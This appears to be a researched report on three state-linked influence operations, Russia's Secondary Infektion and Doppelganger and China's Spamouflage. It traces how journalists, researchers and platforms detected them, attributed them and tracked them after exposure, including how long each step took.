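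DFRLab's *Top Takes* (2019) explains that Facebook supplied the names as numerical user IDs. Without access to Facebook's internal data, DFRLab's researchers looked up the stories the accounts had shared and ran reverse image searches, which find other web pages that show the same picture. A search for a forged tweet attributed to US senator Marco Rubio, for instance, returned articles in French, German and Spanish on several forums.

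The researchers then looked at the profiles behind the posts and repeatedly found accounts that someone had created, used once and abandoned on the same day. Many people join a forum, post once and lose interest, but it was much harder to explain dozens of such accounts posting translations of the same forged tweet. The operators had used each account only once to keep the posts from being connected, and this pattern now helped researchers recognise them.

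Graphika's team extended the search between November 2019 and May 2020. Its most useful links were a few personas that the operators had kept from 2014 to 2016, such as "Steven Laack", supposedly a Swedish immigrant in the United States, and "Josef Hashever", who used a picture of Prince Charles. These personas often republished stories from single-use accounts and sometimes named the source, which let Graphika trace accounts that it could not otherwise have connected to anything. On 6 April 2016, a single-use account published an article based on a forged news page, which claimed that Turkey had been about to open a second front against Armenia. Within five days, four of these personas had repeated it in English, German and Russian, all crediting the same anonymous post.

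The timing of the personas' activity supported the link. They claimed to live in different countries, but their Twitter accounts were most active from Monday to Friday and at similar hours, which Graphika compared to a morning shift in Moscow.

Researchers connected other posts through the forged documents. By April 2020 Graphika had collected about 250 images, nearly all of them suspected forgeries. If a supposedly leaked letter appeared only in posts that already looked like the operation's work, the operators had probably planted it. Where possible, the researchers also asked the supposed authors whether the material was real. The World Anti-Doping Agency, Greenpeace and the Committee to Protect Journalists all confirmed that documents or videos in their names were fakes.

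Graphika also looked for recurring combinations of websites. Many people use Medium, but very few would publish the same article on Medium, a British student forum and the Pakistani civil service forum within a day. As far as Nimmo and colleagues knew, only Secondary Infektion used that combination in 2018.

Language errors helped confirm a match. The writers left out "the" or added it where it didn't belong, struggled with possessives, and wrote questions such as "Why the truth is concealed?" One English headline called the Islamic State group "IG", its Russian abbreviation. Millions of other Russian speakers make the same mistakes in English, and Nimmo and colleagues write that language alone could not have identified the operators. The researchers kept an item only when it shared a strong and distinctive set of features with the others.

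### What the searches probably missed

Strict criteria reduce the risk of including innocent posts, but they also exclude some that belonged to the operation. For example, an article from January 2017 about Theresa May's visit to Donald Trump contained too few distinctive details for Graphika to find its translations reliably. Platforms had also deleted an unknown number of posts over the years for spam or other violations, and Nimmo and colleagues think it highly likely that much of the operation's output is missing. The figure of 2,500 items is therefore a minimum.

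Graphika looked for forged documents, single-use accounts and familiar websites, so it was likely to miss anything the same people did differently. If they also ran a long-term persona that wrote fluently and never shared a forgery, these searches would probably not have found it. The operation may therefore look more consistent than it was. The searches were also likely to miss private messages. Someone emailed the 2019 trade papers to British activists and politicians, and researchers learned of it only because the leak became famous. Earlier forgeries may also have been sent by email without leaving any public trace.

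The method could also have included another group's work. In July 2017 and August 2018, single-use accounts published forged letters warning of Russian help for the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party, which was a strange subject for Russian operators. On 30 August 2018, similar accounts published a supposed leak from the Ukrainian prime minister's office suggesting that Ukraine had faked the warnings.

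Ukrainian officials may have copied the operation's methods exactly, almost two years before Graphika described them in full. Nimmo and colleagues preferred the other explanation, that the operators forged all the documents to discredit Ukraine. This is more plausible because an imitator would have needed to know about a pattern that nobody had yet published. That argument became weaker after June 2019, when anyone could read how the operation worked. Graphika could not rule out an imitator for a Russian-language story from 2020, which claimed that an American programme had developed Covid-19 in Kazakhstan.

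### Almost no readers

The operators' secrecy limited their audience, because accounts gain followers over months and the operators abandoned each one after a single post. Nimmo and colleagues wrote that it would be "hard to envisage a less viral strategy" and judged that the operation had the lowest impact for its effort of any they had studied. Aleksejeva and colleagues checked one story in three languages and found no shares of the English version, 52 of the German and 84 of the Spanish. An October 2016 petition against Hillary Clinton, which the operators probably planted, had 16 signatures by May 2020.

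The operators had done somewhat better with lasting personas. Readers commented on the Blue Man's posts, and in June 2015 a Russian news site associated with the Internet Research Agency repeated a claim by the "American blogger Steven Laack". In mid-2016 the operators abandoned most of these personas, along with what following they had, and relied even more on single-use accounts. Graphika suggests that they may have become more cautious after Russia's hacking of the Democratic National Committee, or decided that such a small audience did not justify the risk of detection.

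Secrecy contributed to the poor results, but many of the forgeries were also crude, and readers laughed at the language. Better writing might have attracted more readers even from single-use accounts, and the clumsy forgeries might still have failed if an account with many followers had posted them. The operators also seemed not to care whether their posts reached anyone. Reddit communities automatically removed their Spanish posts in December 2017, and they were still posting in the same way in March 2019. Nimmo and colleagues suggest managers may have judged the staff by the number of posts they produced.

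A few stories reached more readers, including two that were picked up by outlets with existing audiences. The German service of RT, another Russian state outlet, reported the forged Rubio tweet as genuine three weeks after it appeared. An anti-immigrant website in Germany used one of the operation's fakes in a longer article, which people shared more than 3,500 times.

### The British trade papers

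The operation's one major success also depended on other people to reach an audience. In October 2019 a Reddit user called "Gregoratior" posted documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States, according to Threatpost's *Reddit Says Influence Campaign is Behind Leaked U.S.-U.K. Trade Documents*. The papers appeared to be genuine, but the text around them contained the operation's familiar awkward English, such as "Great Britain is standing on her knees". Single-use accounts posted German versions, and a Twitter account pointed politicians and journalists to the papers.

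The leak gained attention only after someone emailed the papers to activists and the Labour Party. On 27 November, shortly before a general election, Labour presented them as evidence that the Conservatives were plotting to put the National Health Service up for sale in the talks, according to The Moscow Times' *Leak of Classified Papers Ahead of U.K. Election Tied to Russian Operation* (2019). A Labour spokesman would not say how the party had obtained the papers.

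Five days later, Graphika and Reuters pointed out the resemblance to Secondary Infektion. On 6 December, Reddit banned 61 accounts and one community. Twelve of the accounts had helped to spread the trade papers, according to *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, 2019), and many of the others were new to researchers. Reddit said its investigation began with reports of suspicious accounts and information from law enforcement, according to Gizmodo.

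Reddit's announcement came between five and ten weeks after the first post. DFRLab had published the pattern in June, which clearly helped because Graphika could compare the new posts with the old ones. Publicity probably helped too, since the comparison appeared only after Labour had turned the papers into national news, and a forgery that nobody read would not have received the same scrutiny. The warning came too late to prevent the leak from having an effect.

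In August 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had stolen the papers from the email account of Liam Fox, a former trade secretary. In *Operation Secondary Infektion Continues Targeting Democratic Institutions and Regional Geopolitics* (2021), Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on cyber threats, considers it likely that the hackers coordinated with the people who posted the papers. The company could not establish how the papers passed between them.

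### Activity after 2020

Exposure reduced the operation's output but did not end it. The Blue Man published a sarcastic attack on DFRLab in July 2019 and then stopped posting. English posts almost stopped for a time, while Russian ones continued. In August 2021 Recorded Future reported that the operators were still active at a lower level, mainly in Eastern Europe. They often copied a Russian or Ukrainian story onto 20 or more websites over two to three weeks. They had also tried at least once to stir up anti-Muslim feeling on 4chan, an American message board. Most of their methods were unchanged, although Recorded Future found that they had reused at least two personas.

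The operators' identity was still unknown at that point. On the day of the exposure, Facebook had named Russia as the country of origin, and the choice of targets supports this: the operators first attacked Turkey a week after it shot down a Russian jet in November 2015. Aleksejeva and colleagues thought an intelligence service might be responsible, because the operators put secrecy ahead of reaching readers. Recorded Future judged that the Russian state probably sponsored them, but neither team could name an agency.

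Recorded Future also suggested that Ghostwriter belonged to the same family of operations. The analysts who first described Ghostwriter had disagreed, because its operators hacked websites and kept their personas for longer. Mandiant's later finding that Ghostwriter's hackers had ties to Belarus makes it less likely that the operations belonged to a single Russian family.

The attribution lag therefore depends on whether attribution means naming the country or the organisation responsible. It took five years and four months to name the country. By August 2021, seven years and seven months after the first known post, nobody had publicly identified the organisation or anyone who worked for it.

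## Spamouflage: two years to discovery, six to a link with Chinese police

Spamouflage, which some researchers call Dragonbridge, is a Chinese operation that uses fake, bought and hijacked accounts to praise the Chinese government and attack its critics. It was active by April 2017, but platforms and researchers did not expose it until August and September 2019. Meta connected it to people in Chinese law enforcement four years later.

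Spamouflage's operators took far less care than those behind Secondary Infektion, who usually abandoned an account after a single post. According to Meta's August 2023 report (Nimmo, Torrey et al., 2023), a Spamouflage account typically posted the same article five to ten times over a few days. The operators also surrounded their political posts with cat videos and landscape photographs, which is why Graphika named the operation after spam and camouflage.

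### From Twitter's data to one YouTube channel

After a takedown in August 2019, Twitter published more than 3.5 million tweets from accounts that it linked to the Chinese state. Graphika used the tweets to find that several of the accounts had repeatedly shared links to Rumor Shredder, a YouTube channel that mostly attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire and government critic living in New York (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019, *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*).

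YouTube had already removed one channel of that name in the second quarter of 2019, but another had started posting in April. The new channel's first video was identical to one the old channel had published by 23 October 2018, so Graphika concluded that the same people ran both.

The team then searched for the video's Chinese headline and found that five of the removed Twitter accounts had shared the headline or the link within four days in October 2018. On YouTube, seven accounts had posted a video with the same name and pictures. Four of them had uploaded only two seconds of it, probably because their copying software was badly written.

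Searches for other Rumor Shredder headlines turned up more channels, some of which had obviously changed hands. One, called Michael Welsh, had almost 800,000 views, nearly all of them for episodes of *The Good Life*, a British comedy from the 1970s. It stopped posting in September 2016 and resumed on 9 June 2019 with a video, viewed 45 times, that supported the extradition law that had set off mass protests in Hong Kong.

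Links to the videos also led Graphika to Twitter accounts that mixed cooking and travel advice with attacks on Guo, and to two Facebook Pages. One, Lindawong, posted recipes for fish and tofu alongside praise for the Hong Kong police. The other had one follower but had shared posts from many accounts, which Graphika examined next. Several of these accounts had apparently belonged to young men in Bangladesh until early 2019, when they began posting in Chinese, and a friend of one of the men asked in Bengali what he had said.

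Graphika eventually found more than 120 Facebook accounts and Pages that behaved in the same way. It could search for them because the operators reused headlines and videos, but it began looking only after Twitter released its data.

### Why Graphika doubted that a state was involved

Graphika treated the network it had found as separate from the accounts Twitter had removed. The operators seemed to have put the network together in a hurry from accounts sold on the black market, without deleting the previous owners' posts. On Facebook they did not appear to tag real users, organise events or buy advertisements, and almost nobody outside the network reacted to their posts. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that the network was probably the work of a smaller, less professional group of unknown people rather than a state-backed operation.

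This argument was weak even on the evidence available at the time. Analysts at DFRLab and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) had found that the accounts Twitter attributed to the Chinese state were largely spam accounts bought in bulk. Graphika noted in its own report that both these accounts and Spamouflage combined spam and politics and had tiny audiences. A government office can buy cheap accounts too, so poor quality is little evidence of who is paying.

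Graphika had some reason for caution, because supporters of Rumor Shredder might have promoted its videos without taking orders from the people who ran it. Nimmo and colleagues said they lacked the evidence to decide whether this had happened.

*The 5-year Spam*, a later Clemson University study by Warren, Linvill and colleagues, linked the two networks. It compared 14 reports from four institutions and attributed all of the activity to a single operator working in China. The study acknowledges that some of the original reports had not made this connection and says that later evidence supports it, but does not present that evidence. In 2023 Meta found links between a new network and clusters it had been removing since August 2019. This makes the Clemson conclusion more likely, although Meta's finding concerned accounts on its own platforms, not those in Twitter's data.

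### A start date that moved back

When Graphika published its report on 25 September 2019, the network seemed to be about a year old. ASPI had found attacks on Guo dating from May 2017 in Twitter's account data, so the network's known age more than doubled once researchers counted those accounts as part of the same operation.

| Earliest evidence | Date | Delay before Graphika's report |
|---|---|---|
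| Posts known in September 2019 | Second half of 2018 | 9 to 15 months |
| Attacks on Guo in Twitter's data | May 2017 | 2 years 4 months |
| Start date given for the combined operation | April 2017 | 2 years 5 months |
| A fake American described by prosecutors | 2016 | 2 years 9 months to 3 years 9 months |

The April date comes from Warren and colleagues, who do not explain it. Elsewhere in the same study, they write that earlier reports document activity back to June 2017. The difference matters little. If the accounts Twitter exposed were part of the operation, Twitter revealed it a month before Graphika did, and the detection lag was two years and four months.

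The 2016 date would make a larger difference. Chinese police officers created an account that year for "Stacey Altman" of Sparks, Nevada, according to a complaint by American prosecutors described in a Bloomberg article in Stars and Stripes (2023). But the article does not say when the account first posted or what it posted about.

### The harassed human rights group

After 2019 Meta kept removing clusters of these accounts under its general policy on inauthentic behavior. Nimmo told NPR, in Michigan Public's *Meta says Chinese, Russian influence operations are among the biggest*, that researchers had long suspected the clusters were connected but could not prove it. He had moved from Graphika to Meta by then, and he took part in both the 2019 exposure and the 2023 attribution.

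Meta's new inquiry began with public reports of attacks on a human rights group on other platforms in late 2022. Meta did not name the group, but it was probably the Spain-based Safeguard Defenders, which had published a report on 12 September 2022 suggesting that China was operating unofficial police stations abroad. Warren and colleagues found that fake accounts responded with cartoons that called the group a puppet of the United States, while newly created accounts posted identical text about the subject at a high rate.

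Albert Zhang, an ASPI researcher, also saw many accounts that imitated the group's Twitter profile. According to the Clemson study, the operators posted the phrase "Chinese transnational policing" so often that Twitter banned it, which prevented people from using it to discuss the report. Counts of likes and shares would not measure this effect, because the operators obstructed a conversation without persuading anyone.

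After the reports about the human rights group, Meta found Spamouflage activity on more than 50 platforms and forums. It removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts, and called Spamouflage the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation.

About 560,000 accounts followed the Pages, but most of these followers were probably fake. The operators appeared to have bought Pages from spam businesses that had already filled them with followers from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. One Page switched from advertising lingerie in Chinese to posting in English about riots in Kazakhstan. The operators also spent at least $3,500 on advertisements, paid for mostly in Chinese yuan, Hong Kong dollars and US dollars.

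### Shifts, proxies and numbered comments

Some of the evidence for central control came from records that only Meta could see. Groups of accounts in different parts of China, some hundreds of miles apart, repeatedly connected through the same proxy servers, often in the United States. Accounts in each group also posted in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, Beijing time, with breaks for lunch and supper. Hobbyists would be unlikely to keep such regular hours, though the posting times alone could not identify an employer.

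Other evidence was visible to anyone who compared posts. Hundreds of accounts on different websites published the same first-person comments about supposedly personal experiences. Some comments still had a serial number attached, apparently because someone had copied them from a numbered list. Strangers might share a commercial proxy service by chance, but they would not also describe the same experiences in the same words. Together, the comments and the proxies suggested that one organisation was supplying both the text and the internet access.

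Meta used repeated mistakes and similar posting patterns to connect the new accounts with clusters from earlier years. The operators wrote "Freud" for "Floyd" in posts about George Floyd, whom American police killed in 2020, and an automatic translation turned Safeguard Defenders into the "Protection guard". They also reused memorable headlines, such as "Queen Elizabeth II Dead or Related to New Prime Minister Truss?" Meta published some of these headlines so that other researchers could search for them.

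Nimmo and Torrey's team also noticed similarities with Secondary Infektion. Both operations often posted on small forums before sharing the links on larger platforms, and both used a British student forum that other influence operations rarely or never used. The team thought operators might learn from one another, partly by reading public reports about exposed campaigns.

Meta said its investigation had found links to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". It did not name them or their unit, or explain how it found the links.

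### The complaint against 34 police officers

In April 2023, four months before Meta's report, American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, over a similar operation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*. The officers allegedly belonged to the "912 Special Project Working Group", which worked from a ministry building in Beijing and had created thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites.

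Prosecutors had obtained some of the group's internal documents, including a guide for new members on how to open accounts with temporary email addresses and interact with other users, so that the group would not appear to be "flooding" a platform. The group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without detection. Officers worked around the clock in shifts of four to ten, according to SC Magazine's account of the FBI's affidavit.

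Headquarters allegedly also sent the officers assignments. In May 2022 it told them to use the second anniversary of Floyd's death to publicise racism and police brutality in the United States, Stars and Stripes reported, and an account run by the group then posted repeatedly about him. The officers also had a standing order to harass one prominent critic, whom the complaint calls Victim 1 and whose description closely matches Guo.

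The complaint gives an example of the personas working together. In September 2021, a Facebook account under the name Marlon Pindos, supposedly from the Philippines, posted a video accusing a Chinese critic in New York of bragging and cheating. "Lacey Sutton" called the man disgusting in Chinese, "Charlotte Gray" agreed in English that he was a liar, and "Julie Torres" of Wisconsin asked why he wasn't in jail.

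No court has tested these allegations. All the defendants are believed to live in China, which makes a trial unlikely, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman rejected the accusation as American "manipulation of facts". The two charges were conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment, according to HSToday. Neither required prosecutors to establish how far the network extended or whether researchers already knew it under another name.

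### What connects the police unit to Spamouflage

The connection between the two findings depends mainly on separate statements by Meta's staff, because the prosecutors did not use the name Spamouflage and Meta did not name the 912 group. Nimmo confirmed to a reporter in August 2023 that the social media activity in the American case was part of Spamouflage, but would not detail the technical evidence, according to The Record's *Chinese law enforcement linked to largest covert influence operation ever discovered*. A Meta spokesperson and private researchers later also told CNN that the activity was part of Spamouflage, in a report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station.

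Graphika was more cautious, probably because it lacked access to Meta's login records. Its vice president of intelligence, Jack Stubbs, told The Record that the company had found only limited connections in public sources and had low confidence in them.

The published details are consistent with a link. Guo was an early target of Spamouflage, and prosecutors say the officers monitored his accounts every day. Prosecutors also say several of the group's Facebook accounts used the same device and an internet address in Texas, which resembles the shared American proxies Meta described. But many people attacked Guo, and the Internet Research Agency had also used American servers. Without Meta's statement, these similarities would not be enough to identify the police unit as part of Spamouflage.

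It's also unclear how much of Spamouflage the 912 group ran. The defendants worked in Beijing, while Meta found operators in many parts of China. An FBI agent said in an affidavit, cited by CNN, that the operation appeared to involve "hundreds" of officers across the country, which would fit Meta's findings better. The 34 defendants may work in one office of a larger organisation, or the police may share the work with unidentified contractors.

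Twitter linked Spamouflage accounts to the Chinese state in August 2019, two years and four months after the operation began. Prosecutors described the police unit in a complaint in April 2023, but readers could not have known that the complaint concerned Spamouflage. Meta publicly linked the operation to the police in August 2023, so the attribution lag for that link is six years and four months.

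### More targets after exposure

Spamouflage grew after its exposure, whereas Secondary Infektion posted less. Spamouflage began with two or three subjects on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. Warren and colleagues found that by late 2022 its operators covered at least a dozen subjects on well over a hundred platforms and websites. Over two weeks in August 2022, a hashtag urging Taiwan's leaders to surrender appeared almost 70,000 times on Twitter, and nearly all the accounts using it belonged to the operation. Google's Threat Analysis Group disrupted more than 50,000 instances of Dragonbridge activity in 2022.

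Removals changed where the operators posted. Meta thinks its automated systems pushed them toward smaller forums, where they could post an article and then share the link on larger platforms. They could easily replace lost accounts because they had put little into any of them. Removing one copy of an article also achieved little when hundreds remained on other sites.

Spamouflage continued after prosecutors and Meta had linked it to Chinese police. In September 2024 Graphika published a report, listed in its *Reports & White Papers*, on Spamouflage accounts that posed as American voters. In January 2025 Graphika reported that the operation had, for the first time, directly called for the overthrow of a foreign government, that of Spain. Chinese operators had also impersonated human rights organisations that criticised Beijing.

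In April 2026, researchers found 90 Facebook profiles and 13 Instagram profiles attacking candidates and leaders before an election for the Tibetan parliament-in-exile, which represents Tibetans who have fled Chinese rule. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) attributes the profiles to Spamouflage with high confidence. The accounts shared one post more than 300 times without attracting any real users, although another post started a discussion in a Tibetan group. The operators had improved their pictures with AI image generators, and Graphika had found them using AI in a related campaign on Tumblr and X.

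Some of the Facebook profiles had already taken part in a campaign against the same Tibetan leader, Penpa Tsering, in July 2022. They had therefore stayed online for almost four years, through Meta's removal of more than 7,700 accounts in 2023. A platform may miss some of an operation's accounts even after the operation has been exposed and the company knows the operators' habits and has years of records to search.

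The operation was still active in the summer of 2026. *Save the Date for Spamouflage* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026) describes accounts on Facebook and X that spread altered flyers for events in the United States and Europe critical of the Chinese government. Graphika had not seen the operators try this before. The targets included protests by Tibetan and Uyghur groups and an event organised by Safeguard Defenders. A false flyer needs to mislead only the few people who planned to attend, so the operators could disrupt an event even with their usual small audiences.

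## Doppelganger: found within months and still running years later

Doppelganger is a Russian campaign that began by publishing false articles on copies of well-known news websites, mainly to weaken European support for Ukraine. It was active by May 2022, and the German news site t-online exposed it on 30 August that year, after three to four months. Its operators abandoned many of their Facebook Pages after one post, much as Secondary Infektion's operators had done with their accounts. But they also copied newspapers, bought advertisements and registered dozens of web addresses, which left traces for investigators to find. The campaign continued despite its early exposure and was still active in 2026.

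### From a fake poll to a takedown

EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that researches disinformation, named the campaign. In *Doppelganger*, Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) counted at least 17 cloned news organisations, including Bild, Der Spiegel, The Guardian and the Italian agency ANSA. Each clone looked like the original but had a slightly different address, such as bild.llc instead of bild.de. Articles on the clones claimed that Nazis ran Ukraine, that Ukraine had staged the massacre of civilians at Bucha, and that German gas prices would triple because of the sanctions on Russia.

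The news agency RBC Ukraine gave the earliest public warning with a known date on 11 July 2022, when it told readers about an imitation of its website. The fake site was running a poll that asked Ukrainians whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. On 22 July a fake Bild site reported that 68% had chosen Russia. EU DisinfoLab later examined similar polls on another Bild clone and found that the operators had written the results into the website's code before anyone voted.

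RBC Ukraine's warning concerned only its own clone. By mid-August people were also reporting cloned news sites to a fact-checking organisation, according to Mimikama's *Nachgebaute Nachrichtenseiten*. T-online noticed a copy of its own website on 26 August, as its reporter Lars Wienand explained in DW's *Fake news sites steal media brand names* (2022). T-online wrote to the hosting company in the Netherlands, and the copy had disappeared by 29 August, but it then reappeared on a server in Colombia. Wienand eventually found more than 30 fake sites.

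*Forged government documents and fake news sites*, by the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, dates t-online's article "Putins Troll-Armee greift Deutschland an" ("Putin's troll army attacks Germany") to 30 August. Prompted by t-online, EU DisinfoLab began its own investigation that day. On 27 September it published its findings, and Meta announced that it had removed 1,633 Facebook accounts, 703 Pages, one group and 29 Instagram accounts. Meta called the operation the largest and most complex Russian one it had disrupted since the invasion of Ukraine. CORRECTIV credits the reports by t-online and the broadcaster ZDF with leading Meta to the operation.

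EU DisinfoLab's 2022 report acknowledges that t-online had already uncovered part of the network. So does *Pro-Kremlin Network Impersonates Legitimate Websites and Floods Social Media with Lies* (2022) by ISD, a research institute that had helped t-online. Yet EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub* states that the organisation first exposed the operation in September 2022, and a European Union text republished in European-Security's *Doppelgänger Strikes Back* repeats this. Dating the exposure to 27 September would add four weeks to the lag.

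The starting date makes a larger difference. *Deutschland im Fokus der pro-russischen Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“* (2024), a technical report by the German Foreign Office, dates the campaign's start to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

| Possible start | Date in 2022 | Time until t-online's article |
|---|---|---|
| Start given by the German Foreign Office | Late February | About 6 months |
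| Registration of a related website, RRN | 10 March | 5 months 3 weeks |
| Start given by EU DisinfoLab | May | 3 to 4 months |
| Registration of the first known clone | 5 June | 12 weeks |

The campaign's accounts often promoted RRN, a site that shared some articles word for word with the clones. It was originally called Reliable Russia News, and a Russian government agency for cultural exchange openly recommended it, so at that stage it was closer to ordinary state propaganda. Its owners later renamed it Reliable Recent News and registered a new address without "Russia" in it on 6 June, the day after the first known clone. May is therefore the more suitable starting date for a covert operation.

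### Why newspapers noticed

T-online could recognise the forgery immediately because it hadn't written the articles. Natalia Jaresko had recognised the forged letter in her name for the same reason, but the letter gave her no way to find the forger's other work. The T-online clone's web address did provide a way, because the operators had given their clones of other newspapers very similar addresses. T-online also had a commercial reason to investigate, since somebody was using its name to mislead its readers.

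The operators tweeted links to the clones at the newspapers they were imitating. ISD found 4,286 tweets with such links between 18 July and 19 August. Most were replies to news outlets, and they tagged Der Spiegel, Bild, Süddeutsche Zeitung and several others more than 150 times each. Der Spiegel staff who read the replies to its tweets might have come across a fake Spiegel article. The newspapers were still slow to react. The operators registered the first imitations of t-online's address on 18 July, 39 days before its staff noticed one.

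The campaign could also be found through its advertising. The operators spent about $105,000 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, according to Meta figures reported by ISD. In 2017, only Facebook could search its advertising records for the Internet Research Agency's purchases, but by 2022 outsiders could search Meta's public advertisement library. That August, before Meta's takedown, the Atlantic Council's DFRLab independently found six Pages buying advertisements about Germany's energy crisis (*Russia-based Facebook operation targeted Europe with anti-Ukraine messaging*, 2022). The campaign might therefore have come to light at about the same time even without t-online.

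Alaphilippe and colleagues identified at least 12 advertising campaigns, but the library was incomplete because Meta had classified only a small part of the advertisements as political and had not archived the rest. ISD could analyse 29 advertisements. Those aimed at France were shown between 1.46 and 1.73 million times, and those aimed at Germany fewer than 300,000 times.

The operators tried to hide the clones. Each clone's front page redirected visitors to the real newspaper, so only someone with the exact link could open a false article. Anyone outside Germany who followed a link to a German article saw "Old Sultan", a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm. This hindered researchers in other countries, but it could not keep out journalists in Germany, because the operators wanted people there to read the articles.

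### From five addresses to more than fifty

EU DisinfoLab asked Qurium, a Swedish foundation that provides digital security for independent media, to find out how the clones worked. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger* describes an investigation that started with five web addresses imitating Bild, Der Spiegel and t-online. The operators had registered all five in July and placed them behind Cloudflare, a service that handles a website's traffic and conceals the server that hosts it.

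A secure website has a digital certificate that names the site, so a visitor's browser can check that it has reached the right one. Qurium found the certificate for bild.asia on a server outside Cloudflare's network. The server sent the certificate to anyone who connected to it directly, which revealed where the operators hosted the site.

The investigators then looked for more clones. They had noticed that the operators liked unusual domain endings such as .ltd, .fun and .today, so they wrote scripts to find suspicious addresses with these endings and collected their certificates. They searched for the certificates and found a handful of servers. One held clones of Bild and Der Spiegel, and another held clones of Die Welt and the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ).

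The sites also behaved alike. For instance, their front pages redirected to the real newspapers, and many of the sites had a section called "redir". Qurium used these features to identify more than 50 addresses. One of the fake RBC Ukraine sites, rbk.today, shared none of the technical features, but Qurium listed it separately because the campaign's articles linked to it.

Qurium found its next lead because the operators had mistakenly left the file list of a fake FAZ site open. Anyone could see articles that were supposed to be reachable only through an exact link. The list also included a file called kclient.php, which didn't seem to be an article.

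To find out what it did, Qurium opened the articles through a German internet address and recorded the cookies, the small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Qurium decoded one and found that it matched the format of Keitaro, an Estonian program that tracks visitors to advertisements. Keitaro's published code also contained a file called kclient.php. The cookies had a different campaign number for each article, so the operators were apparently measuring each article's traffic separately. Qurium thought they probably had to report the results to a supervisor or a client.

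Qurium also downloaded 15 videos from the clones. The filenames all followed one pattern, beginning with the date. ISD worked out that the last letter stood for the newspaper, such as B for Bild or S for Der Spiegel. The original files had Russian names, and the editing computers used three time zones, including that of Irkutsk in Siberia.

This was strong evidence that one group ran the websites, but it did not identify the group, because anyone can change a computer's clock or give a file a Russian name. Alaphilippe and colleagues pointed to Russia as the likely origin, but they declined to make a formal attribution and could not entirely exclude a false flag.

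### Structura and the Social Design Agency

In December 2022, about seven months after the campaign began, Meta attributed it to the Russian IT firm Structura and the Social Design Agency (SDA), a public relations firm in Moscow. As with Spamouflage, outsiders had to take much of the finding on trust.

The European Union imposed sanctions on both companies in July 2023, 14 months after the campaign's first known activity. By June 2024, according to the German Foreign Office, the EU, France, the United States and Meta had attributed Doppelganger to the two firms. The four may not have reached that conclusion independently.

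In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it was seizing 32 web addresses used in the campaign, according to Diálogo Américas' *Russian disinformation campaign creates climate of chaos, say experts*. The department also published some of SDA's internal documents. European media obtained a much larger set the same year, so people outside Meta and the governments could finally read what SDA had written about its own work.

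### What the company's files revealed

The 2024 leak contained about 3,000 files. Most were fake news stories, social media posts and spreadsheets recording the staff's work, according to *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*, the Swiss site watson's version of a t-online report from May 2026. The files documented the company's close ties to the Kremlin and its plans to strengthen two German parties, the Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance.

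Journalists obtained a smaller leak in 2026. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 files dated from May 2023 to April 2026. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had studied the earlier files, told t-online that the new ones were ultimately more revealing because they included screenshots of internal conversations.

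In October 2026 the investigative outlet The Insider published findings from another set of documents, hacked correspondence between SDA and the Russian Presidential Administration. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that the administration set up the team in 2022 under the official Sergei Kiriyenko and SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze. Technical records had linked the websites to one another and Meta had named the companies, but neither could show who in the Kremlin gave the instructions.

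The files also contain instructions. In early June 2024, an operative received a request for false stories to discredit the Paris Olympics, with a suggestion for guides telling visitors how to protect themselves from terrorism and infections.

Some of the hacked files concerned activity that investigators could not have found by tracing websites. The files included reports on Stars of David painted on buildings in Paris in November 2023. In Germany, saboteurs used expanding foam to disable hundreds of cars shortly before the 2025 federal election and left stickers that seemed to blame the Green Party. Prosecutors already suspected that someone in Russia had organised the sabotage, and a conversation between SDA employees supports that suspicion, according to *Russland weitet verdeckte Operationen gegen Deutschland aus*.

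Leaked files can be forged, and most of the 73 that Bloomberg reviewed do not carry SDA's logo. European officials and researchers consider them genuine because they resemble the documents published in 2024. Baker and Bengani also checked historical internet records and confirmed that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed, nearly all of them on one Russian server address that also appears in the files. This match would have been difficult to fake. But many of the files are proposals, and to win contracts, SDA may have promised more than it later did.

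### New websites after exposure

The operators continued after t-online published its article. Of the 51 addresses for which Qurium lists registration dates, 36 were registered before the article and 15 from 9 to 17 September 2022. The operators also moved the files of a fake FAZ site from one address to another. According to CORRECTIV, Meta observed that new sites appeared faster once it began to block the old ones. ISD found the campaign still active on Facebook and Telegram two days after the takedown.

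By June 2024 the German Foreign Office was describing dozens of fake websites and hundreds of thousands of fake social media accounts, which had published millions of posts on X. The campaign's methods were well documented by November 2024, when CeMAS, a German research centre that studies conspiracy theories and disinformation, reported that it had persisted despite the measures against it. CeMAS thought authorities, platforms and researchers needed to use the available measures consistently and together.

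These figures do not show how fast the campaign grew. Meta's 1,633 accounts were on Facebook, while the German Foreign Office counted accounts on X, where nobody had made a comparable count in 2022. The 32 addresses in the American case are only those that prosecutors moved to seize.

The operators could easily replace what they lost. They had already copied the newspapers' designs, so a blocked clone needed only a new address, and they had never relied on long-lived accounts with loyal followers. The sanctions barred European companies from doing business with SDA, but they could not close its Moscow office or stop its client, the Russian state, from paying it.

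SDA was still planning new projects in 2026. One document from January describes a German copy of Wikipedia with 200,000 pages, meant to influence search results and the answers of AI chatbots. Bloomberg found three similar sites for Armenia that were created that month. Their hosting company had since suspended them. Doppelganger was also active again on Meta's platforms after its month-long pause.

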